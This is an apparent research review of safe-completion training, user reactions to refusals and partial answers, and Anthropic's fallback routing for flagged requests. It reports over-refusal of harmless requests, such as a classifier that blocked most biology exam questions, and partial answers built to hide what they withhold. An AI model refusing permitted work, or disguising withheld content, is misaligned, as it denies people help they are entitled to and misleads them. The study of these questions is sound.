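All four models answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations four times. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, including cybercrime and biological weapons. The rest involved hate, sexual content or sensitive information. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, and automated graders judged whether each answer was safe under OpenAI's policy and how helpful it was.

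In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point more helpful on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on all three types of prompt.

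OpenAI then had people rate the answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers saw each pair of answers in random order and were not shown the models' names or OpenAI's policy.

| | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Matched model, safe-completion | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

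Reviewers called the remaining comparisons ties. The share of answers with the lowest safety rating was a third lower for the safe-completion model than for the model it was matched with, and half as large for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3. When asked which answer better balanced helpfulness and safety, reviewers again tended to choose the safe-completion answer.

The matched pair is better evidence about the effect of training, because GPT-5 Thinking also differs from o3 in architecture, other data and general ability. Those differences may explain some of its 5-point lead in safety. The lead in helpfulness is almost the same in both comparisons, at 23 and 24 points, so greater ability probably explains little of it.

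Even comparing the matched pair doesn't establish which part of safe-completion training caused the difference. The two models learned from different supervised examples and then from different rewards, so a model with only one of these changes might have done just as well.

### Partial answers or better refusals?

The helpfulness scale gives a hard refusal a 1, an answer that offers only safety education a 2, one that partly addresses the request or suggests concrete alternatives a 3, and a full answer a 4. A model that stops giving hard refusals will therefore score higher even if its users learn nothing about what they asked.

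This probably explains much of the largest gain, which was on malicious prompts. The model should rarely give malicious users any of what they ask for, so most of the extra point presumably came from adding reasons, warnings and alternatives to refusals. That supports explained refusals over unexplained ones. The matched model's helpfulness rose only slightly on dual-use prompts, where partial answers should matter most.

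The experiment would have been more informative with a third model that refused the same prompts as the refusal-trained model but always explained why and suggested an alternative. If that model had been as helpful as the safe-completion model, partial answers would have contributed little to helpfulness.

The improvement in safety on dual-use prompts is harder to explain this way. A refusal-trained model is unsafe on these prompts mainly when it treats the request as innocent and answers in full, as o3 did with the fireworks. Polite refusals wouldn't help, because the model isn't refusing. The dual-use result is therefore the best evidence in the study for training a model to limit the harmful information it gives. It doesn't prove that partial answers are necessary, though, since a model that refused more of these prompts would also have been safer.

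Another reason to discount the automated helpfulness scores is that the test gave points for offering alternatives and good reasons, which the safe-completion model was rewarded for during training and the refusal-trained model was not. The human ratings are more convincing on this point because reviewers simply chose the more helpful answer. But the reviewers hadn't asked the questions and didn't need the answers, so actual users might choose differently.

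Some flaws in the measure favour safe-completion, but another could work against it. The team averaged helpfulness over safe answers only, so a model's score can fall when it replaces unsafe answers with safe partial ones. For example, a refusal-trained model might respond to 100 dual-use prompts with 50 safe full answers that each score 4, 20 refusals that each score 1, and 30 unsafe answers. Its average over the 70 safe responses is about 3.14. If training turns the 30 unsafe answers into safe partial ones that each score 3, the average over all 100 becomes 3.10, even though the model is much safer and no less helpful on the other 70 prompts. The small gain on dual-use prompts could therefore understate the improvement.

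### How harmful the failures were

Unsafe answers range from a careless hint to a working recipe, so the team also had a reasoning model grade harm as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. In both comparisons, unsafe answers from safe-completion models tended to be less harmful than those from refusal-trained models.

The published figures are clearest for biology, where the team used 620 prompts. Fully detailed answers to most of them could help someone cause biological harm. The safe-completion model was as safe as its matched refusal-trained counterpart and about half a point more helpful. Among unsafe answers, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's were rated moderate or high harm (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's.

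The share of unsafe answers that are seriously harmful can fall without any reduction in serious harm. Suppose a refusal-trained model gives 20 unsafe answers, of which 10 are serious. Safe-completion training then turns some of its refusals into partial answers, 20 of which leak something minor. The new model gives 40 unsafe answers, of which 10 are serious. The serious share has fallen from 50% to 25%, even though the new model gives as many serious answers as before and 20 more minor ones.

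GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers to the biology prompts than o3 did, so its rate of moderate or high harm per answer was at most about a third of o3's. Yuan and colleagues repeated the analysis over all answers, safe and unsafe, for the larger set of prompts and found the same shift towards less severe harm.

In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one when malicious users asked about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

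Hard refusal should do best on prompts labeled malicious, because the model can already detect that the user probably means harm. However, the regression was small, and OpenAI's classifier tended to label arguably dual-use prompts as malicious, so some of them may have been less clear-cut. It would still make sense to combine the methods, with partial answers for ambiguous requests and refusals with no information for obviously malicious ones. OpenAI's policy already requires a refusal when a user states a harmful aim, but the trained model evidently didn't always give one.

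OpenAI developed the method, wrote the policy, built the graders and sells the resulting models. It also used private conversations and internal models, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment. The graders scored only the final answer in each conversation, so the experiment didn't measure how much a user could learn by collecting several partial answers.

### An outside test of partial answers

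Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested the behaviour that safe-completion training is supposed to produce, but not the training itself. They wrote 115 sets of prompts with the help of GPT-5.4. Each set contains benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. They sent the prompts to 20 finished models, including three from OpenAI.

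The most surprising result concerns the form of the answer. The team sorted the replies to dual-use prompts into four types, of which refusals were very rare. The other three were:

| Response to a dual-use prompt | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |
| High-level answer on the original topic | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 19% |

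For the drink question, a high-level answer might describe which kinds of substance make people pass out and why, without naming doses. A concrete answer to a safer version of the question would explain how to recognise a spiked drink and what to do next. Both are partial answers, but the high-level one still deals with drugging someone. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that such answers can reveal useful mechanisms or weak points even without giving steps. Similarly, models were less consistently safe when asked to explain or troubleshoot than when asked for a plan or procedure.

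If this is right, a common way to write partial answers, keeping the topic but removing the detail, works poorly. But the 58% figure may make high-level answers look worse than they are, because models may have chosen them for the riskiest prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the safety of every answer, may also have flagged safe ones. In the Microsoft study, GPT-5 raised many false alarms over educational explanations of dangerous subjects.

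The team also discarded severity by reducing the grader's harm score for each answer, which ran from 0 to 3, to safe or unsafe. A vague hint and a complete recipe could both count as unsafe, so the table can't show whether high-level answers were less harmful than direct ones. OpenAI's results suggest they might be, since its safe-completion models failed less severely.

Partial answers did better on usefulness. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a task safely, its helpfulness was 0.04 lower on the dual-use version, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss to legitimate users therefore looks small under the earlier test for whether a partial answer is worth having, but it is unclear how much harm partial answers still allow.

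GPT-5.4 scored highest for useful and safe answers to dual-use prompts, with 0.63 against an average of 0.48, where unsafe answers counted as zero. It still gave some unsafe answers. When the team showed it those prompts again and asked only what kind of response was appropriate, it often said it should limit its answer or refuse. Apparently, GPT-5.4 could recognise the risk but still reveal too much when writing the answer. Other models more often failed to notice the risk, which requires a different remedy.

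Models' answers also still varied with wording. On average, a model answered all the paraphrases of a dual-use prompt safely in 53% of sets, answered them all unsafely in 21%, and gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers in the other 25%. These results show that o3's inconsistency over the fireworks was a common kind of failure. They aren't a fair test of OpenAI's safe-completion method, which was meant to make models less sensitive to phrasing, because most of these models had other kinds of training.

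### Rival training methods

Other researchers have tried to get the benefits of softer responses without giving partial answers. *SafeSwitch* (2025) raised the share of refusals that explain the danger and offer constructive suggestions in every model it tested, as judged by GPT-4. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests are refused. These methods come close to the third model that OpenAI's experiment lacked. If users mostly want a reason and another source of help, a company could provide both without the risk of disclosing harmful information.

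*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* describes a small model, SEAR-1.5B, that is rewarded for exploring dangerous interpretations of a prompt in its reasoning and for finishing with a safe answer. When a prompt is ambiguous, the model should look for a harmless interpretation that lets it help. The intended result resembles the safer versions in *OpenSafeIntent*, where the model answers a different question properly instead of answering the original one vaguely. Uppaal and colleagues describe Oyster-I, a 2025 project by Duan and colleagues, as favouring guidance and safer alternatives over hard refusals.

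A reward can also be graded without measuring severity. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses probabilities from IBM's guard model, Granite Guardian, as a continuous reward on harmful prompts. It scores the reasoning and the final answer separately and gives a higher reward when the model being trained recognises the danger early. A separate reward for harmless prompts discourages refusals. Granite Guardian's probability measures confidence, while the safety score in OpenAI's formula is meant to fall as severity rises. If Granite Guardian is as overconfident as most of the guard models in the calibration tests, many of its rewards will be close to 0 or 1, making the reward nearly binary in practice.

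Some developers still train mainly on two outcomes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. For harmful prompts, the better answer is safe and the worse one is unsafe. For safe prompts, the better answer is helpful and the worse one is an over-refusal. These pairs discourage both unsafe answers and over-refusals, but they don't directly teach the model when a partial answer would be better than a refusal.

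*Safe Transformer* (2026) builds the binary choice into the model. The model computes a graded safety score for each prompt, then thresholds it at zero to produce a single bit. The model helps if the bit is 1 and refuses if it is 0, in the style of a few stock sentences such as "I can't do that." The training data pairs each of about 9,000 prompts with both a helpful answer and a refusal, so only the bit determines which one the model produces.

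Binary refusal keeps only the sign of the harm score, but an auditor can read the decision directly, without the difficulty of checking partial answers.

### Partial help in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to follow instructions except in certain categories "that require refusal or safe completion". Two months after the paper on safe-completion, the company's stated rules thus included partial help as well as refusal.

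A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The value therefore leaves room for both hard refusal at firm boundaries and graded responses based on consequences.

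The change in practice may be small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the absolute prohibitions had not changed and that the new document was similar overall to the old one. Mowshowitz also describes new guidance on following the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, under which the model should ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives where needed. The training experiments mostly leave out the option of asking users why they want the information, though someone planning harm can lie about the reason.

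The Spec describes what OpenAI wants, and its models may not match it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

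## Experiments on how users react to refusals and partial answers

The reviewers who preferred OpenAI's safe-completion answers were judging replies to other people's questions. Other researchers have asked people to rate replies as if they had asked the question themselves, or have studied votes and conversation logs from real users. In nearly all of these studies, people disliked refusals, and they disliked partial answers much less in the studies that included them. What a company should do about this is less clear, because participants also liked false answers and answers that suited a harmful purpose.

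### Five replies to the same question

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four ways to refuse a request: a brief denial with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one and one that diverted the user to something else. They ran one study on requests beyond the model's technical abilities and another on requests that a social policy ruled out. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and least useful, and generally appreciated the diverting one. None of the four gave the user part of what they had asked for.

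Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three of these styles and added partial and full answers. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They used 20 harmless-looking questions, each paired with a benign and a malicious motive. Someone asking "How do vaccines work?" is either a medical student with an assignment or a speechwriter who plans to claim falsely that vaccines are harmful. Someone asking how to light a fire without matches is either going camping or planning to destroy evidence. They kept a motive only if at least five of six annotators agreed on whether it was benign or malicious.

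GPT-4o wrote the replies in advance, in five styles:

- **Direct refusal:** the chatbot declines in a few words and gives no reason.
- **Explained refusal:** it declines and says why.
- **Redirection:** it declines and offers related, safer information.
- **Partial answer:** it gives general information with no usable detail, and never mentions that it is holding anything back.
- **Full answer:** it gives everything the user asked for.

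Each participant used four chatbots, one each for dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot one question with a benign motive and one with a malicious motive, and rated each reply from 1 to 7 right after reading it, which produced 3,840 ratings. Half of the participants got full answers when their motive was benign and the other four styles when it was malicious. The other half got the reverse. Everyone saw four full answers and one reply in each of the other styles.

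These are the average ratings, calculated from the study's regression results:

| Reply | Helpful | Satisfying | Transparent | Ethically appropriate | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 5.96 | 2.30 |
| Partial answer | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 5.34 | 3.41 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.51 | 4.61 |
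| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 3.60 | 5.15 |

Compared with a full answer, a partial answer lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points and a direct refusal lowered it by 3.45. The partial answer also lowered every other positive measure by less than half as much as the direct refusal did.

Zheng and colleagues also compared partial answers with better refusals, which OpenAI's training experiment couldn't do. Explaining a refusal or adding a redirection raised satisfaction by 0.7 or 0.8 points, while a partial answer raised it by about two points. For these questions, users wanted some of the information, not only a more considerate refusal.

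This finding may not generalize far, though, because the questions included "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" and a request for classic jokes. A chatbot has no good reason to refuse to discuss a balanced diet, so an explained refusal was bound to look silly. People might accept an explanation more readily if they had asked about nerve agents.

### Why satisfaction can't measure safety

Participants preferred full answers even when playing someone with a malicious motive. The next table shows the ratings for each motive, again calculated by adding the study's published coefficients.

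| Reply | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Ethically appropriate, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

Participants playing an identity thief were almost as pleased with a full answer as those playing a notary. They also rated the full answer as more ethically appropriate than any kind of refusal. A model tuned to maximise these ratings would answer everything.

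That doesn't mean the participants approved of harm. Zheng and colleagues screened the replies for harmful content, and a correct account of how vaccines work does little to help someone who wants to lie about them. Participants may have reasonably concluded that the chatbot should answer such a question no matter who asked it. Because the replies were screened, we can't tell from the study how people would rate a full answer that was actually dangerous.

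Zheng and colleagues concluded that participants with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those with a benign one. Their results don't support this. In their design, the style of the reply and the motive together determine which half of the participants a rating came from. The regression includes style, motive and half, so its separate coefficients have no unique values, and only the sums in the table are meaningful. Those sums show that participants with a malicious motive were *less* dissatisfied with direct and explained refusals, by 0.6 or 0.7 points, and about equally satisfied with partial answers. We would expect this if people can tell when they deserve to be refused.

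The ratings are still useful for estimating what share of usefulness a partial answer loses. By the earlier test, a partial answer is worth having only if that share and the share of harm it lets through add up to less than 1. For participants with a benign motive, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.9 points and a partial answer lowered it by 1.6, so the share of usefulness lost is about 0.4, compared with the 0.2 assumed in the worked example. If rating points are a fair measure of loss, which is a big assumption, a partial answer is worth considering only if it lets through less than about 60% of the harm, or about 50% if the alternative is an explained refusal.

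The ratings do not help with the first share. The partial answers that participants liked resemble the high-level answers that *OpenSafeIntent* often counted as unsafe.

### Partial answers that hide what they withhold

In this study, Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as one that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague". They instructed GPT-4o not to say that it was refusing part of the request, and they describe the result as an illusion of compliance.

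The illusion partly worked. Participants rated partial answers about 1.3 points less compliant than full ones, so they noticed that something was missing. Yet they rated partial answers 4.41 for transparency about what the chatbot had chosen to disclose, slightly above the 4.25 for explained refusals, even though explained refusals were more honest because the chatbot openly said that it was declining and why.

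A vague answer can mislead people with good reasons for asking. Suppose a worried parent asks the question about what to mix into a drink, and the model replies that many substances affect consciousness and their effects depend on several factors. The parent can't tell whether the model lacks the information, misread the question or is withholding an answer. They may assume there is nothing more to know, when they could have learned a lot from a poison-control line. After a refusal, they would at least know to look elsewhere.

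An open partial answer would avoid most of this. It could describe the signs of a spiked drink and what to do next, then say that it has left out substances and doses. Zheng and colleagues didn't test one. The closest reply they tested was redirection, which is open about declining. It scored 1.3 points lower for satisfaction than the disguised partial answer. But redirection also moves to a safer topic, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the honesty and how much from the missing information.

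There are two reasons for a model to hide that it has left something out. Listing the missing details tells a would-be poisoner what to look up, and admitting the omission invites them to argue or rephrase the question. The model can reduce the first risk by naming only the kind of detail it withheld, such as "doses". It can't do much about the second, but a determined user would probably notice a vague answer and push anyway.

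Disguising a partial answer also affects people who never ask anything dangerous. Once users know that a model is sometimes vague on purpose, they have reason to doubt all its vague answers. The undisclosed limits on Anthropic's Fable 5 model raise a similar concern. For most ambiguous requests, saying openly that an answer is partial seems clearly better, unless users turn out to hate it.

One user interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) preferred hard refusals to soft ones, in which the model steers to another topic using stock phrases inside a longer reply. She talked to chatbots often and had learned to spot soft refusals. She said they could feel gentler to newcomers but were "camouflaged" for regular users and made it harder to work out what was going on. Hard refusals made her feel ashamed, but "they're easy to identify". This is one person's view,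 but it suggests that a study in which each person sees a single partial answer could miss a drawback that grows with use.

### What models do and what reward models prefer

In the second part of their study, Zheng and colleagues checked how often models give partial answers by default. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, on 45 harmless-looking questions and 440 harmful-looking ones from another test. They sent each question with no stated motive, with a benign one and with a malicious one. They then used GPT-4o to sort the replies into the five styles.

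The models used partial answers less often than other ways of declining. The GPT-4 models relied most on direct refusals, Claude tended to redirect, and OLMo 2 was the most cautious overall. Most models changed their replies when given a motive. On the harmless-looking questions, they often answered in full for a benign motive and declined in various ways for a malicious one.

This may be going out of date, since the models in this test predate GPT-5 and its safe-completion training. Li and colleagues tested mostly newer models on plainly harmful requests, which models should usually refuse, and partial answers were still rare. But Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave partial answers to the ambiguous requests in *RefusalBench*, where such answers are most likely to be useful.

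In the third part of the study, Zheng and colleagues gave all five styles of reply to five widely used reward models, which score a main model's answers during training, and to GPT-4o acting as a judge. Partial answers often ranked last, below even direct refusals. Several of the models ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious, but two ranked the full answer first on the harmful-looking questions, whatever the motive.

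Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial answers, and that this partly explains why models seldom give them. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't train a model to test it. The low scores may also be reasonable, because GPT-4o was instructed to be vague and a reward model should score vague writing lower. A better test would include partial answers that are specific about the safe part of the topic and open about what they withhold. OpenAI's safe-completion reward would score such answers highly.

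### Refusals on ethical grounds

A weakness of role-play is that nobody in the study needed the answer. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users type their own prompts, see answers from two models and choose the better one. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them that was right 88% of the time, and applied it to 49,938 single-turn comparisons.

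| Answer | Share of all answers | Wins overall | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | – |
| States an ethical concern but tries to help | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |
| States a technical limit but tries to help | 5.7% | 30% | 25% |
| Refuses for technical reasons | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Refuses for ethical reasons | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |

The other comparisons were losses or ties. Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after adjusting for which models were competing, the length of the answers and how closely they matched the prompt. Users get no answer in either case, so the difference probably comes from what the refusal implies about them. A technical refusal, such as one saying that the model can't look up today's gold price, doesn't imply that the user did anything wrong. Yet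 most of the refusals that Li and colleagues studied cited ethics, although those prompts were harmful and the criticism was often fair.

The second row of the table is the best available evidence on open partial answers, which state a concern and then help anyway. After the same adjustments, these replies lost only 7 points. Users evidently don't mind stated concerns much, which weakens the case for disguising them.

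It isn't quite the right comparison, however, because Pasch's category includes full answers with a warning attached as well as hedged and incomplete ones. In one example, the model says that it doesn't encourage gambling and then supplies the betting formulas. The votes can't show how users would have reacted if the model had withheld the formulas and said so. The category is also small, and Pasch had only about 100 hand-labelled examples of it to train the classifier.

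Ethical refusals won about 9 percentage points more often when they were one standard deviation longer, and slightly more often when they stayed closer to the user's topic. This fits Wester and colleagues' finding that people dislike brief denials most.

Users also seemed more tolerant of refusals when the prompt was risky. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation service flagged the prompt and 7% when it didn't. Pasch takes this as a sign that people accept refusals they see as justified. Another possible reason is that flagged prompts are more likely to make both models refuse, and a refusal has a better chance against another refusal than against an answer. The comparison doesn't adjust for that. Developers may find it more useful to know that 70% of the ethical refusals followed prompts the service hadn't flagged, including requests for light-hearted jokes and for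 ways to cheat in video games.

### Explanations lose their effect when refusals are frequent

Chatbot users rarely judge a refusal in isolation, because they have usually seen the same system answer other questions. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how often a system refused. Each of their 599 US participants read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and rated the replies from 1 to 5.

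The refusals in this experiment were about missing knowledge, not harm. The system said it couldn't answer, and for some groups it added that it had found too little or conflicting information. Each participant was in one of five groups. One group saw no refusals, two saw 2 refusals in 18 replies, and two saw 4 in 18. In each pair, only one group got explanations. The remaining replies were split evenly between true answers and false ones that the researchers had prepared.

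| Satisfaction with refusals | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals in 18 replies | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals in 18 replies | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Explanations raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when refusals were rare. When refusals were frequent, the gain was 0.18 points and was not statistically significant. People may stop accepting explanations from a system that keeps failing them. Repetition may also have weakened the effect, since the experiment had only two explanations and participants in the frequent condition saw each one twice. Explanations that fitted the question might have kept more of their effect.

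Even the "rare" condition, at one refusal in nine replies, involves far more refusals than most people encounter. The result suggests that an explanation is worth giving to an ordinary user who is refused once in a few hundred requests. A toxicologist who is refused several times a day is closer to the frequent condition, and explanations may do little for them. The company has to refuse that user less often or find another response.

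Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They rated true answers highest, false answers about three-quarters of a point lower, and refusals about a point and a half below that. Satisfaction ratings therefore fail to measure accuracy, just as they fail to measure safety, and Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on them could learn to guess instead of admitting ignorance.

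Refusals lowered ratings of individual replies more than ratings of the system as a whole. Overall ratings of the system, which covered trust, competence, warmth and usefulness, didn't differ significantly between the five groups. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.38 with no refusals and 3.21 with rare, explained refusals. Participants rated the system's other answers no more accurate when it sometimes refused, although they could have taken its willingness to say "I don't know" as a sign that it was more confident in those answers.

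People whose answers to a short questionnaire showed a strong dislike of uncertainty did prefer the system that never refused, by about 0.4 points. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Removing refusals to please these users would therefore expose them to more errors, which they are less able to spot than other users are.

These findings may not all apply to refusals about harm. An explanation that cites missing information points to a limitation of the system, while one that cites safety may suggest that the user has bad intentions. The votes in Pasch's study indicate that people mind safety refusals more, so such refusals could be more unpopular than these ratings imply, and explaining them could help less. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, explanations of safety refusals did raise satisfaction, but each participant saw only one.

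### Refusals in conversations about mental health

A refusal can do more than annoy someone in distress. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had been refused.

Several users objected that the model had misunderstood them. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young, and the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt that the system was no longer on his side and began to wonder what it would do with the information he had shared. Another user asked about a prayer ritual and was told that the model couldn't break curses. Both wanted the model to ask what they meant before refusing. A clarifying question is a middle option between answering and refusing that takes little effort, at least for honest people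 who have been misread.

Some users also disliked the standard advice to seek help elsewhere. One avoided the US crisis line, 988, because she feared a call could bring the police to her home. Another found it insulting to be told to see a doctor, as if he hadn't thought of it. The professionals mostly supported such referrals anyway, because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will take a model's reply. They suggested offering a choice, for example by asking which of two crisis services the person would be more likely to use.

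Opinions of refusals also seemed to soften with time. Participants rated the effects of a set of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the first few hours and 4.07 for the longer term. One user who had been furious when ChatGPT told him to get help later decided that the advice had been right. The long-term ratings are predictions about other people's cases, and Tang and colleagues took those cases largely from news stories and Reddit posts, which favour bad experiences. Still, people are probably angriest in the seconds after a refusal, which is when both Zheng and Nahar measured their reactions.

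### From role-play to real users

The experiments provide fairly convincing evidence that people at first sight rank full answers highest, then partial answers, then explained refusals and redirections, with bare refusals last. Chatbot Arena visitors voted in a similar way on their own prompts. The sizes of the gaps are much less certain. Zheng and colleagues couldn't check whether participants stayed in role, and the participants had nothing at stake. Someone who wanted to impersonate a stranger would care whether the reply worked and would be unlikely to give a vague one 4.1 out of 7. The malicious half of that study is best read as evidence of what ordinary people think a malicious user should get.

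Ratings of a single reply don't capture what happens later in the conversation. A harmless user who gets a partial answer can explain their purpose and perhaps get more, which would make partial answers better than their ratings suggest. A harmful user can also keep asking and combine the answers.

The samples are narrow as well. Zheng, Nahar and Tang all recruited in the United States, and about three-quarters of Nahar's participants used AI tools at least a few times a week. Cultures differ on which refusals are rude and on what it means to be advised to call a crisis line.

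Conversation logs avoid the role-play problem. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it sometimes refuses a prompt that it answers for someone else. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to compare near-identical prompts and estimate how much a refusal changed the chance that the user would send another message. The logs cover 15 models, some in two sets of conversations, and gave 13 estimates precise enough to use. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

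Real users do react to refusals, but less uniformly than the ratings suggest, and the reaction depends on who is asking. A refusal from GPT-4o reduced the chance of another message by 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample chosen for its risky prompts. Without matching, the effects can look far too large, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model says. Users of one model, Koala, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only about 3 points of that remained after matching.

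A further message after a refusal can be a bad sign. After refusals from GPT-3.5, 41% of users' messages were empty, which made the model try again and often produced what it had just refused. Of the non-empty messages, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. A company that tracked only continued use would count all these messages as success, and would count someone planning an attack who gave up after a refusal as a lost user.

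Kireyev's data come from older models on sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and the analysis only counts each reply as a refusal or not, so it can't show how ordinary users respond to partial answers. A controlled trial could, but companies are reluctant to run trials that compare refusals with full answers because some users would have to receive dangerous information. Comparing partial answers labeled as partial with ones presented as complete avoids that problem, since both can withhold the same details.

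## A deployed alternative to refusal: passing flagged requests to a weaker model

A company can change which model answers a request instead of training a model to hold back. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In its apps, it sent requests that the classifiers flagged to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Nobody has run a controlled trial of this, but there are now figures on how often the safeguards intervened and tests of their downsides for honest users. There has also been a public dispute over whether users should know when a safeguard has weakened their answer.

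### How fallback works

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's launch announcement describes classifiers that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier detects such a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice about the switch.

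According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Partial answers, by contrast, rely on a capable model to recognise the dangerous detail and leave it out every time. With fallback, the company can test the weaker model's abilities in advance and rely on the results for every flagged request, which avoids much of the difficulty of auditing partial answers. Opus 4.8 was also already on sale, so a malicious user who got an answer from it gained nothing they couldn't have got by choosing that model themselves.

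This argument fails if the weaker model is dangerous. Opus therefore has its own safeguards, which can block requests that Fable 5's classifiers pass to it.

The same flagged request could get a useful answer for one customer and a refusal for another, because not every customer got the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, explains that developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 received an outright refusal unless they had set up a retry on Opus 4.8.

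### Why Anthropic cast the net wide

Anthropic knew that its classifiers would flag many harmless requests. It thought that Fable 5 could give attackers help they couldn't get from a search engine, and that criminals would work hard to get it because cyberattacks can be lucrative. If a classifier flags only plainly dangerous requests, an attacker can get past it by making the request look a little more innocent.

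Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. A disguised request then has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In biology and chemistry, Anthropic sent most requests to Opus 4.8. The company had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, but it was no longer certain this was enough. In one test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models (Anthropic's name for this tier) had no specific training for the task, yet they did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

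Flagging requests broadly also allowed an earlier release. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the company improved the classifiers. Programmers got the model sooner, while biologists had to keep using a weaker one. This tradeoff is defensible under the cost rule, since a missed bioweapons request could be catastrophic and a false alarm does less harm with fallback than with refusal. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to release early.

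### What an average of 5% hides

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. As with over-refusal, a few people can bear most of the burden, so the overall rate could be this low even if Fable 5 hardly ever answered biology students.

An unsigned and undated report, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tested this with the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. It put them to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while the classifiers on Fable 5 blocked 43.

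| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

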